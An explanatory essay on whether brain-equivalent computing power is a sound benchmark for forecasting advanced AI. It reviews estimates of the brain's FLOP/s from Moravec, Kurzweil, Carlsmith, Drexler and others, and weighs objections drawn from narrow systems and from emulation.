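# Is brain-equivalent hardware the right benchmark for advanced AI?

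## What the benchmark is and what the objection says

Brain-equivalent hardware is computer hardware that can do as much useful computation per second as a human brain. Since the 1980s, some AI forecasters, most famously the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, have estimated how much computation a brain does and when machines that powerful would become affordable. They have used that date as a rough guide to when human-level AI would arrive. Critics reply that the benchmark is misleading because machines need not imitate brains, plenty of valuable work takes little computation, and a system could be powerful or dangerous without being able to do everything a person can.

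In February 2025 the podcaster Joe Rogan asked Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked chess player in the world, whether he could beat his phone at chess. "No, no chance," Carlsen said. According to Onmanorama's *World No. 1 Magnus Carlsen cannot beat his smartphone in chess* (2025), Carlsen was then rated 2833, while Stockfish 13, a chess program that elite players use to prepare for games, was rated around 3550. Such a program plays chess better than any human and does nothing else, and its makers didn't need to know how much computing a brain does. The objection is that we would therefore learn little about the future of AI from the news that a computer had matched a whole brain.

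That depends on what the match consists in, and a few terms need fixing first.

### Operations, costs and kinds of system

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is how many of these a machine does per second. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, gives about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the V100, a graphics chip that then cost around $10,000, and about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion. The two differ by between three and four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

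FLOP/s measures only how fast a computer does arithmetic. The computer also has to store data and deliver it to its arithmetic units on time, and without enough memory and bandwidth those units sit idle. Carlsmith's figures for the brain assume that memory and bandwidth are adequate, so they aren't enough to determine which actual computers would suffice.

A system's running compute is the computation the finished system needs to do a task, and its training compute is the total computation that went into producing it by learning. The two can differ enormously. ResNet-152, a program that sorts photographs into categories, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. On a V100 at full speed, classifying the image would take a ten-thousandth of a second and training would take a little over a day. Training takes so much computation because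 it consists largely of running the system again and again. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played about 5 million games during training.

A narrow system, such as Stockfish or ResNet-152, does one task or a small family of tasks. A general model, such as a large language model, is a single trained system that handles a wide range of tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, similarly define "general-purpose AI" as models and systems able to do a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. A general model's abilities can still be uneven. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" because these systems succeed at some hard tasks but fail at some easy ones.

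Much of the dispute also depends on the distinction between emulating a brain and matching its function. To emulate a brain is to copy its working parts in software closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. A functional match does a task as well as a brain does, by any method. Chess programs, for example, match and exceed human players without emulating their brains. They search through trees of possible moves and score the positions they reach.

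### What "brain-equivalent" can mean

The most usable definition comes from *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Under this definition, hardware is "human-level" when it can do as many computations per second as a human brain, for roughly the cost of employing a person or less. If a person costs $100 an hour, hardware that lasts three years and runs around the clock could cost about $2.6 million up front and break even.

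The price in that definition is easier to interpret than "as many computations as a brain", which AI Impacts qualifies by saying that one must first adopt "some natural interpretation" of the brain as a thing that computes. Carlsmith looked for a standard interpretation and came to doubt that one exists. People who call a computer brain-equivalent may mean any of four things, which correspond loosely to the groups Carlsmith distinguishes.

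They may mean that the computer does the same number of operations per second as the brain, but that number depends on what counts as an operation in a brain. Nerve cells signal to one another with electrical pulses, called spikes, which affect other cells at junctions called synapses. One could count the spikes that arrive at synapses. Counting each opening and closing of the ion channels, the tiny gates in the cell membrane that produce the spikes, would give a far larger number. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge. One can build bridges out of bricks, but the question has no answer until somebody explains what they want to know.

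They may mean that the computer could emulate a brain. The compute required then depends on the level of detail. Among the estimates that Carlsmith collects, one 2008 study alone ranges from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a coarse model of populations of neurons, to 10⁴³, for a model that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. There is no single correct level, even for machines that engineers understand completely. Carlsmith's example is the MOS 6502, an old microprocessor, running the video game *Donkey Kong*. A program that plays the game "the way the chip does it" could imitate every transistor, only the logic gates, or just the chip's overall architecture. Emulation can also greatly overstate the compute needed to match a machine's performance. A transistor-by-transistor simulation of a V100 would need many more FLOP/s than the V100 itself performs.

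They may mean that the computer could match what the brain does, by any method, given the right software. This meaning is closest to Carlsmith's own estimates. On this approach, a task is a specified relationship between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour. The computer doesn't have to be conscious or resemble neurons. The brain can provide evidence that some amount of computation is enough. But if the only bridge you have ever seen contains 100,000 bricks, you know that many are enough and very little about how few a better builder would need.

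Or they may mean that there is enough computation to train a system that matches the brain. This is a total, measured in FLOP, while the other meanings all concern a rate, measured in FLOP/s. It is one of a wider family of estimates Carlsmith describes, which cover only systems that people could find or build. Of these, Carlsmith favours the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to do the brain's tasks will use, because it bears most directly on when such systems will arrive. That figure is also hard to estimate, because doing so requires knowing what kinds of training produce what kinds of ability.

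One computer can easily be brain-equivalent in some of these senses and not in others. It might have more than enough power to run a functional match but fall many orders of magnitude short of what a detailed emulation needs. Training the functional match might also take far more computation and data than are available. A predicted date for "brain-equivalent hardware" therefore means little unless the forecaster says which sense is meant.

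### The case for the benchmark

In *How AI timelines are estimated*, Katja Grace (2015) of AI Impacts reviewed the analyses of AI timelines that the project could find, and about half of them extrapolated from hardware. These analyses typically estimate how much computation the brain does, extrapolate the falling price of computing to find the year in which brain-equivalent hardware becomes cheap, and then add a guess for how long the software will take.

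Two months later, Grace (2015) considered two extremes to explain why that year might matter. At one extreme, the brain runs on easy algorithmic ideas. Once somebody has enough hardware and makes a modest effort at brain-like software, the result will be about as good as a human brain, so human-level AI arrives at about the same time as the hardware. At the other extreme, the brain depends on big algorithmic secrets. Replacing those secrets with brute force would take "unimaginable warehouses of hardware", and the year in which computers match the brain has no special importance. Most possibilities lie in between, with hardware and software both helping somewhat, so the hardware date is informative but not decisive. Grace concluded that, across the whole range, the arrival of human-level hardware is a "disproportionately likely time" for human-level AI.

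The argument is about probability and requires only a modest chance that the first extreme is true. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that algorithms are easy and AI arrives in the same year as the hardware, and spreads the remaining 80 percent evenly over 80 years, starting with that one. The hardware year then gets 21 percent, compared with 1 percent for each of the others. The forecaster can think hardware is quite likely a side issue and still consider AI much more likely to arrive in that year than in any other.

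By the same reasoning, the benchmark remains useful after the date has passed. Grace pointed out that if computers had clearly exceeded the brain's level and advanced AI had not arrived, one could rule out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important, and might reasonably expect a longer wait.

The date also depends on what price counts as affordable. Moravec looked for brain-equivalent machines at about $1,000. Grace thought that someone would build a human-level AI by the time the hardware cost $1 million at the latest. Grace then estimated that prices were falling by an order of magnitude every four years. At that rate, the thousandfold difference in price shifts the date by about 12 years, even with the same estimate of the brain's computing power.

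### The objection

Grace had already made much of the case against the benchmark in the earlier essay. Hardware and software can substitute for each other, but the recipe treats brain-level hardware as a minimum, as if human-level AI needed a fixed quantity of each. In Go, a sophisticated program called MoGo, with enough hardware for 64 simulations, played about as well as a weaker program, FatMan, with enough for 1,024, though each of FatMan's simulations probably took less computing. If one regards the brain as a chess-playing machine, the recipe also implies that computers should have reached human level at chess when their hardware matched the brain's, but they reached it much earlier. Human engineers wrote a more efficient chess player than evolution had produced, in part because evolution had not selected for chess ability. Grace added that the brain did not obviously evolve for AI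 research either, so a machine that could do that job might also come before brain-level hardware.

Put as an argument in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. A machine need not work as a brain does in order to do what a brain does.
2. Many useful tasks need far less computation than a brain performs.
3. Systems that do such tasks, singly or in combination, can be powerful or dangerous.
4. So brain equivalence is the wrong threshold for forecasting advanced AI.

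Under premise 1, a system has to match what the brain does but doesn't have to emulate it. Premise 2 is about the computation needed to run a system, not the computation used to produce it. We can't infer how much computation went into producing a program from the fact that it runs on a phone.

Premise 3 contains two claims. The first is that narrow systems, each needing little computing power, could together amount to something like general ability. The second is that a system could change the world, or endanger it, while lacking much of what people can do. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" in a way consistent with the second claim, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He allowed that such AI might arrive "despite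 lacking many abilities humans have". His examples include systems that speed up research in a few very important areas of science while remaining limited elsewhere, and systems that greatly reduce the labour of interpreting surveillance data.

The two claims need separate tests because either could be true without the other. A surveillance system might be dangerous by itself even if no collection of such systems ever amounted to a general intelligence. And a collection of narrow programs might become powerful only once the programs could together do about as wide a range of tasks as a person, in which case breadth would still matter.

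Premise 4 is easy to confuse with a more familiar complaint, Carlsmith's "basic objection" to the classic forecasts. That objection is that hardware is not enough, because someone also has to create the software, which in machine learning means finding the computation and data to train it. It tends to move the expected arrival of AI later than the hardware date, whereas the four-step objection implies that powerful systems could appear earlier, on weaker machines.

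Premise 4 also doesn't follow merely from showing that advanced AI can do without brain-level hardware. Grace's argument for a disproportionately likely time never required such hardware. Even the sceptical February essay described two cases in which the benchmark could still be useful. First, a forecaster with no idea whether human engineers are better or worse than evolution at designing minds could still use the brain's level as a median estimate, with AI as likely to need less hardware as more. Second, if it takes a lot of clever software to replace a little hardware, then very different designs would all need roughly the brain's level of computing, and the hardware date would be a good estimate for most of them. Grace knew of no strong evidence on how much software it takes to replace a given amount of hardware.

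## How the brain's computing power is estimated

Estimating when brain-equivalent hardware arrives requires a figure for the brain's computing power. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015) surveys published estimates ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Grace estimated in the same year that the price of computing was falling tenfold every four years. At that rate, the lowest and highest figures would give dates 64 years apart.

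Better neuroscience would remove only part of this spread, because researchers measured different things. Some counted the signals that pass between neurons. Some estimated how much computation it would take to simulate the brain's electrical activity or its chemistry. Others took one task that part of the brain performs, estimated how much computation a machine needs for a similar task, and scaled that up to the whole brain.

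### Counting signals and simulating cells

The simplest method multiplies the number of synapses in the brain by the number of spikes that reach each one per second, and then by the number of operations counted per spike. Carlsmith lists about ten such estimates, ranging from roughly 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second. In 1996, for example, Robert Freitas assumed 10¹⁰ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, signalling ten times a second. That gives 10¹⁴ bits a second, which a computer processing 64 bits per operation could handle with a little over 10¹² operations per second. Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, a hundred signals a second and five bits per signal. He counted every bit as an operation and arrived at about 10¹⁷. Both used the same method, but Bostrom assumed 500 times as many signals and counted 320 times as many operations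 for each one.

Ten estimates that all count events at synapses are weaker evidence than they look. As Carlsmith points out, if those events are the wrong thing to count, all ten estimates are unreliable.

The assumed firing rates are often too high as well. A neuron can fire more than a hundred times a second, but the energy this takes limits its average rate. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire about 0.16 times a second on average. According to Lennie, an average of 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

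In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by starting with about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. He assumed that each could reset in five milliseconds, which gives about 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second. He then allowed 1,000 calculations per event, to cover complicated interactions in the neuron's branches, and reached 10¹⁹ calculations a second for a simulation of an individual's brain. But according to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he thought 10¹⁶ would be enough to match the function of all the brain's regions, because models of whole regions need far less computation than models of all their parts. This well-known figure happens to equal his count of synaptic events, which is probably too high. If neurons fire once a second or less, 10¹⁴ connections carry at most 10¹⁴ spikes a second, about a hundredth of Kurzweil's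 count.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked a different question in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. They estimated what it would cost to run a copy of the brain at various levels of detail. AI Impacts gives their figures for the three levels that participants at a workshop thought most plausible:

- 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a spiking neural network, which represents neurons as units that exchange spikes
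- 10²² FLOP/s for electrophysiology, which adds the currents and voltages in the parts of each cell
- 10²⁵ FLOP/s for the metabolome, which also follows the concentrations of chemicals in the cells

These estimates are for three different simulations, so an average of them would be meaningless. The choice of level also shifts the projected dates by decades. Sandberg and Bostrom project that $1 million would buy enough ordinary computing hardware for the spiking network in 2042 at the earliest, for electrophysiology in 2068 and for the metabolome in 2087. Carlsmith considers the estimates very rough. The inputs for the spiking network appear to be 10¹⁵ synapses, ten operations each and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ operations a second.

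### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith's 2020 report is the most thorough attempt to make sense of this literature. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can. He tried four methods, which he called mechanistic, functional, limit and communication.

He put the most weight on the mechanistic method. It assumes that a process inside a cell affects what the brain can do only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets the signals right can leave out the rest of the biology.

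The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives about 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive every second across the brain. In the simplest model, each arrival takes one FLOP, which adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per arrival to cover complications, such as how a spike's effect rises and fades. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the synapses.

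The model also has to calculate when each neuron fires. The simple units in artificial neural networks need around 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic description of the currents that produce a spike, need about a million. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks learning fits in the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. Other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that drift between cells, tend to be slower, less precise or rarer than spikes, and he doesn't expect them to add much.

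For the same biology, the estimate depends heavily on how often a synapse's operations are counted. Carlsmith counts them only when a spike arrives, but many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With a thousand steps a second, even one FLOP per update comes to 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

The range could also be wrong for deeper reasons. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, and the network needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons would need 10²¹ FLOP/s. But counting parts can greatly overestimate a machine's computing power. The V100 graphics chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Assuming one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can really do. Estimates based on counting the brain's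 parts may be too high for the same reason. One analysis suggests that about ten variables are enough to describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons, in which case modeling every neuron involves a lot of unnecessary computation. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures more convincing overall, though he notes that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computing power is enough than that it is necessary.

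The limit method uses physics to set a ceiling. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, and the brain runs on only about 20 watts. Sandberg calculated in 2016 that this allows at most about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he thinks it unlikely that anyone would need more FLOP/s than this kind of limit allows to match the brain. The ceiling also helps explain the largest published figures. An emulation at the metabolome level would perform about 500 times as many operations as Sandberg's calculation allows the brain, and most of them would simulate chemistry with arithmetic, which the brain doesn't have to do.

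The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast information moves within it. Engineers rate some supercomputers in TEPS, or traversed edges per second, which measures how quickly a machine follows the links in a large network. AI Impacts estimated that the brain performs between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. In a sample of eight supercomputers, the ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS was fairly steady. If the same ratio held for brains, a brain would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. AI Impacts had not investigated whether it does, and there is no obvious reason why a ratio that suits computer designers should also occur in biology.

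The functional method estimates the computing power needed for one of the brain's tasks and scales that up to the whole brain, as Moravec and Drexler do in the estimates below. Carlsmith gave this method less weight than the mechanistic method.

Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He put the chance that matching it requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 percent. At the 2020 price of V100 chips, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost about $100,000, and 10²¹ would have cost about $100 billion. He also suspected that his choice of experts favoured lower figures. Some of them thought simple models were adequate until somebody showed otherwise, while others wanted proof before ignoring any of the brain's complexity.

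None of the four methods finds the minimum computing power needed to do what the brain does. The most efficient way to do a task may be unlike how the brain or any existing AI system does it, so Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ is a guess at what would suffice. It gives no reason to think that a machine with a tenth of that computing power must fall short. People can easily forget this when a forecast uses the number, as Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra's did to estimate when developers could train advanced AI.

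### Moravec's retina

The classic functional estimate comes from *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), which predicted that cheap, sufficiently powerful machines would arrive in the 2020s. Moravec started with the retina, a sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Neuroscientists understood it unusually well, and Moravec knew from his own work how much computation a robot needed for similar operations. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain, and each carries a signal about edges or motion in one small patch of the image. The calculation has four steps.

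1. For each image, the retina makes a million detections, one per fibre.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions per detection, or 100 million for the image.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second. Matching it takes 1,000 million instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS.

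Moravec's estimate is 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s if an instruction counts as one FLOP. He saw support for it in the chess computer Deep Blue and in the rule of thumb that computers tend to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS (million instructions per second). He reckoned that 10¹⁴ synapses could store about 100 million megabytes, which by this rule corresponds to about 100 million MIPS, the same as his estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since the one-to-one ratio reflects what computer buyers find convenient.

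Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons. He acknowledged that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together, so his figure is the computing power needed to match the brain's functions and would not be enough to emulate the brain.

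The fourth step is the shakiest. Moravec scaled by volume, but by his own figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would have given one million MIPS. The most powerful supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million, so by that estimate the hardware had matched the brain before the essay came out. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith's shorter summary of his own work, also considers scaling by mass, synapses and energy use. The possible factors range from 10³ to 10⁶, so Moravec's figure for the retina implies anywhere from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the brain.

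The starting figure is also doubtful. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to different levels of light and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. More recent neural networks that predict the retina's output on natural images would need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina. The upper figure equals Moravec's estimate for the entire brain. Scaling up from these networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith treats this only as weak evidence that his own range is too low, because the networks may well use far more computation than the retina's job requires. The retina is also more specialised and changes less with experience than most of the brain, which weakens any extrapolation from it.

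### Drexler's ratio

Twenty years later, machines could do more than find edges, and the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, used three newer systems in a similar way. Drexler wanted to avoid equating a synapse with some number of FLOP, since the two have so little in common. He compared fractions instead. His reference machine performs 1 PFLOP/s, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In 2017 the chipmaker NVIDIA sold a machine of about that speed for $150,000. For any task that both machines and people do, Drexler calculated

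R = (fraction of the brain that the task would use) / (fraction of the 1 PFLOP/s machine that it uses)

If a task takes a thousandth of the brain's capacity and a hundred-thousandth of the machine's, the machine could do 100 times as much of that work as the brain, so R is 100. Engineers can measure the machine's fraction, but the brain's fraction is a judgment about what share of its current activity would be needed to do only the machine's task. That share excludes forming long-term memories, and Drexler treats the computation needed for training separately.

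For vision, Drexler used Inception, a Google network that sorts images into 1,000 classes about as well as people do. At ten images a second, Inception needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or 10⁻⁵ of the machine's capacity. The visual cortex makes up more than 10 percent of the brain, and Drexler assumed that Inception's task would occupy about 1 percent of the visual cortex, or about 10⁻³ of the brain.

For speech, Drexler used Deep Speech 2, Baidu's system for transcribing spoken English and Mandarin, which needs about 10⁹ FLOP/s to keep up with a speaker. The brain areas that handle sound and meaning probably make up more than 1 percent of the brain, and he allotted a tenth of that to transcription. For translation, he used Google's neural translation system, which needs about 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate a sentence every second. He thought a human translator plausibly devotes 1 percent of the brain's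 activity to comparable work, which covers vocabulary, syntax and idiom but not broader understanding.

| Task | Fraction of the brain | Fraction of the machine | R | R if the brain fraction is ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 10 |
| Transcribing speech | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 100 |
| Translating sentences | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 10 |

Dividing 10¹⁵ by R gives implied estimates for the brain of 10¹³ FLOP/s from vision and translation, and 10¹² FLOP/s from speech. These are at or below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Drexler concluded more cautiously that a 1 PFLOP/s machine probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw capacity, by a factor of about ten or more.

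R shrinks in proportion to the brain fraction, as the last column shows, so Drexler's conclusion would hold even if he had overestimated every fraction tenfold. The machine would lose its advantage on vision only if the image task used 10⁻⁵ of the brain or less, equivalent to fewer than a million of its 86 billion neurons. Drexler thought it hard to defend any value below 10⁻³ or above 10⁻¹ for this kind of visual processing. He used the lowest figure in that range, which was the least favourable to his conclusion. The highest would have made R 10,000.

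### How much the choice of task matters

That wide margin allows only for error in the fractions, which describe something nobody can observe. No part of the brain performs the same task as Inception. The visual cortex also helps to control movement and predict what will happen next, and people can recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of thing. Networks of that generation also failed on altered images that wouldn't fool a person. Drexler acknowledged that machine and neural tasks are never the same, and asked readers to choose their own fractions using neuroscience, introspection and judgment.

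Estimates of the brain's computing power based on image classifiers depend heavily on how much of the brain's work the classifier is assumed to do. Carlsmith considered EfficientNet-B2, which uses 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to classify ten images a second, and put the visual cortex at 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. If the classifier did everything the visual cortex does, the whole brain would need only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s. If it does a hundredth of what a tenth of the brain does, as Drexler supposed, the estimate is 10¹³. If it does a ten-thousandth of what that tenth does, the estimate is 10¹⁵.

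Drexler could also only use tasks that machines already did well, which may be the tasks for which brains are least efficient. Arithmetic is an extreme example. Moravec put a person's ability at general-purpose calculation below one instruction a second. If arithmetic took up 1 percent of the brain, a 1 PFLOP/s machine could match the person with 10⁻¹⁵ of its capacity. R would then be 10¹³, and the entire brain would be equivalent to 100 FLOP/s.

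That estimate is not credible, because brains did not evolve to do arithmetic. One remedy is to use tasks that brains do efficiently, which was part of the case for using the retina. Image labelling, transcription and translation fall somewhere between seeing and long division in how efficiently brains do them, but it is hard to say where. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, expected the brain to do at least some tasks nearly optimally while using most of its resources. A machine would need about as much computation as the brain to do such a task, and a sample of early AI successes would be unlikely to include it.

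Some of the best-known estimates of the computation general human ability requires are therefore extrapolations from very narrow tasks. Even Kurzweil supported his figure with a program that locates sounds and a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum. This creates problems for both critics and defenders of the benchmark. Critics often note that machine vision or speech recognition takes little computation. But by Moravec's and Drexler's reasoning, if vision takes little computation, so does the whole brain's work, and brain-equivalent hardware will arrive sooner. Defenders who use these low figures have to assume that the rest of the brain's work resembles the sampled task closely enough to scale up from it. Anyone who thinks general intelligence needs something that narrow systems lack should distrust the extrapolation, and is left with the estimates that count or simulate the brain's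 parts.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly reuse the older numbers. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, within a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and treats the brain as a convenient unit without claiming that this much computation would reproduce a mind. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, starts from Carlsmith's figure but raises it by one to two orders of magnitude for the hardest tasks, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. *GATE* also allows for an error of two orders of magnitude in either direction. Carlsmith, by contrast, leaned towards lower figures, partly because human engineers don't face all of evolution's constraints.

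*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which describes a new way of modelling the brain in hardware, gives a higher figure. One calculation gives 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and another gives 6.2 × 10¹⁸. The first range is the product of 86 billion neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 operations per neuron at each step, and 1,000 to 2,000 steps a second. The number of steps is based on the shortest possible gap between two spikes, so the range is for a brain in which every neuron fires as fast as it can. With the average rates that Carlsmith used, 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the same formula gives about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. The higher figure therefore measures peak capacity and isn't evidence that the brain does more than previously thought.

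The most detailed recent evidence comes from a review of brain emulation, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. In it, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) concluded that the hardware requirements remain "radically uncertain" because nobody yet knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. The question remains open even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and whose connections biologists published a map of in 1986. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. By 2025, some models reproduced specific behaviours.

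Zanichelli and colleagues also estimated the computing power needed to run two simplified models of the human brain. The simpler model uses the simplest common kind of spiking neuron. The other divides each neuron into five compartments, applies the Hodgkin-Huxley equations to them, and lets synapses strengthen or weaken over short periods. If every neuron and synapse is updated constantly, typically every tenth of a millisecond, simulating a human brain would take a very large cluster of chips. Systems such as xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 chips and a theoretical peak of more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s at low precision, could do it. If synapses update only when a spike arrives, the computing power needed falls by several orders of magnitude. Neither model includes the slower changes that store new memories.

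Processing speed may not be the main obstacle to emulating a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the links between chips as the chief bottlenecks for simulating a mammal's brain. Between Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 and the American supercomputer El Capitan of 2024, processing speed grew about 42,400-fold and memory capacity only about 540-fold. A supercomputer could therefore reach the FLOP/s estimated for a human brain well before any machine could run the emulation on which that estimate is based.

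## Whether a machine must work like a brain to match it

A shortage of memory would hold back AI only if AI had to emulate a brain. According to the objection's first premise, it doesn't have to, because a machine can do what a brain does without working like one. Engineers have built working systems that imitate the brain closely, loosely and not at all.

### Degrees of imitation

The closest imitation of a brain is emulation, and some of the most complete attempts so far are of fruit flies. In 2026 the Janelia research campus and Google released a map of the neurons and connections in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a builder's account of a simulation based on that map, describes 166,700 simulated neurons joined by about 25 million connections. A webcam serves as the fly's eyes. The motor neurons drive the legs of a small walking machine, whose motion sensors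 feed the fly's sense of balance. The program updates the whole network 10,000 times per simulated second. It runs about 1.5 times as fast as real time on one consumer graphics card, but a human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons.

These simulations are far from being copies of flies. Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations that followed the map's release and wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "We have not uploaded flies." Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems put an earlier fly brain into a simulated body, and it walked and groomed itself. But according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), it can't form memories, because it has no rules for changing its connections. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the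 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, identifies a lack of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better emulations. So if emulation were the only route to AI, the hardware could be ready long before the neuroscience.

Artificial neural networks borrow only the brain's general design. DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, consists of layers of simple units and learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between units. Its largest version has 40 layers and about 7 billion of these adjustable numbers, called parameters. Unlike most neurons, its units don't fire in spikes. It learns by backpropagation, a procedure that works out how much each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts that parameter accordingly, and the brain may well learn in some other way.

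Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, didn't imitate the brain. It relied on search and on a scoring formula that its engineers had written. Some programs combine search with a neural network. Stockfish, for example, has used a small one to score positions since 2020.

Deep Blue is enough to establish the premise for chess. For the rest of what brains do, people usually argue by analogy with flight.

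### Birds, brains and aeroplanes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), AI forecasting researcher Daniel Kokotajlo attacked a common argument that advanced AI is far away. According to this argument, the brain has some important property, such as the ability to learn from little data, that nobody knows how to give to a machine. Since evolution took a very long time to produce that property, engineers will probably need a long time too.

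Kokotajlo asks us to suppose that a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for transformative AI. He thinks human brains would still look the same as they do now. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, be hard to carry around and be even harder to give birth to. A much longer childhood would give predators more chances to eat the child. Animals with instincts and efficient shortcuts would therefore do better than animals with bigger, simpler brains, even if the simple design worked. Evolution also tries out millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so finding clever designs takes little extra search. And some of the brain's complexity may keep animals pursuing reproduction without making them more capable.

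If brains would be complex and efficient whether AI was easy or hard to build, their complexity is very weak evidence about which is true. Suppose the brain was certain to be complex if AI is hard, and 90 percent likely to be complex if AI is easy. Learning that the brain is complex should then raise someone's estimate of the chance that AI is hard from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

AI may still be difficult to build, but a better argument for that would have to show that transformative AI requires the brain property it cites, and that developers won't find a way to produce that property soon after they can train large enough networks for long enough. Aeroplanes succeeded without many of the properties that matter to birds. They don't flap their wings or take off from rough ground, and they use energy much less efficiently.

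Kokotajlo guessed that powered flight had to wait for engines with enough power for their weight. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected the power-to-weight ratios of as many engines as he could find, and they compared these with the ratio for bird muscle. The engines' ratio rose over time, and powered flight arrived at about the time it matched that of bird muscle. The Wright brothers' engine was close to this level. Kokotajlo concludes that progress in engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, though insight and experiment determined who invented it.

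Aeroplanes don't work like birds, yet a quantity measured in birds would have predicted roughly when they arrived. Kokotajlo uses this analogy to defend a benchmark based on the brain against the objection that machines can work differently. His milestone is the point at which developers can train a network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime, so it covers training compute as well as the size of the finished system. Someone can accept that AI needn't imitate the brain and still expect it to arrive at about that point.

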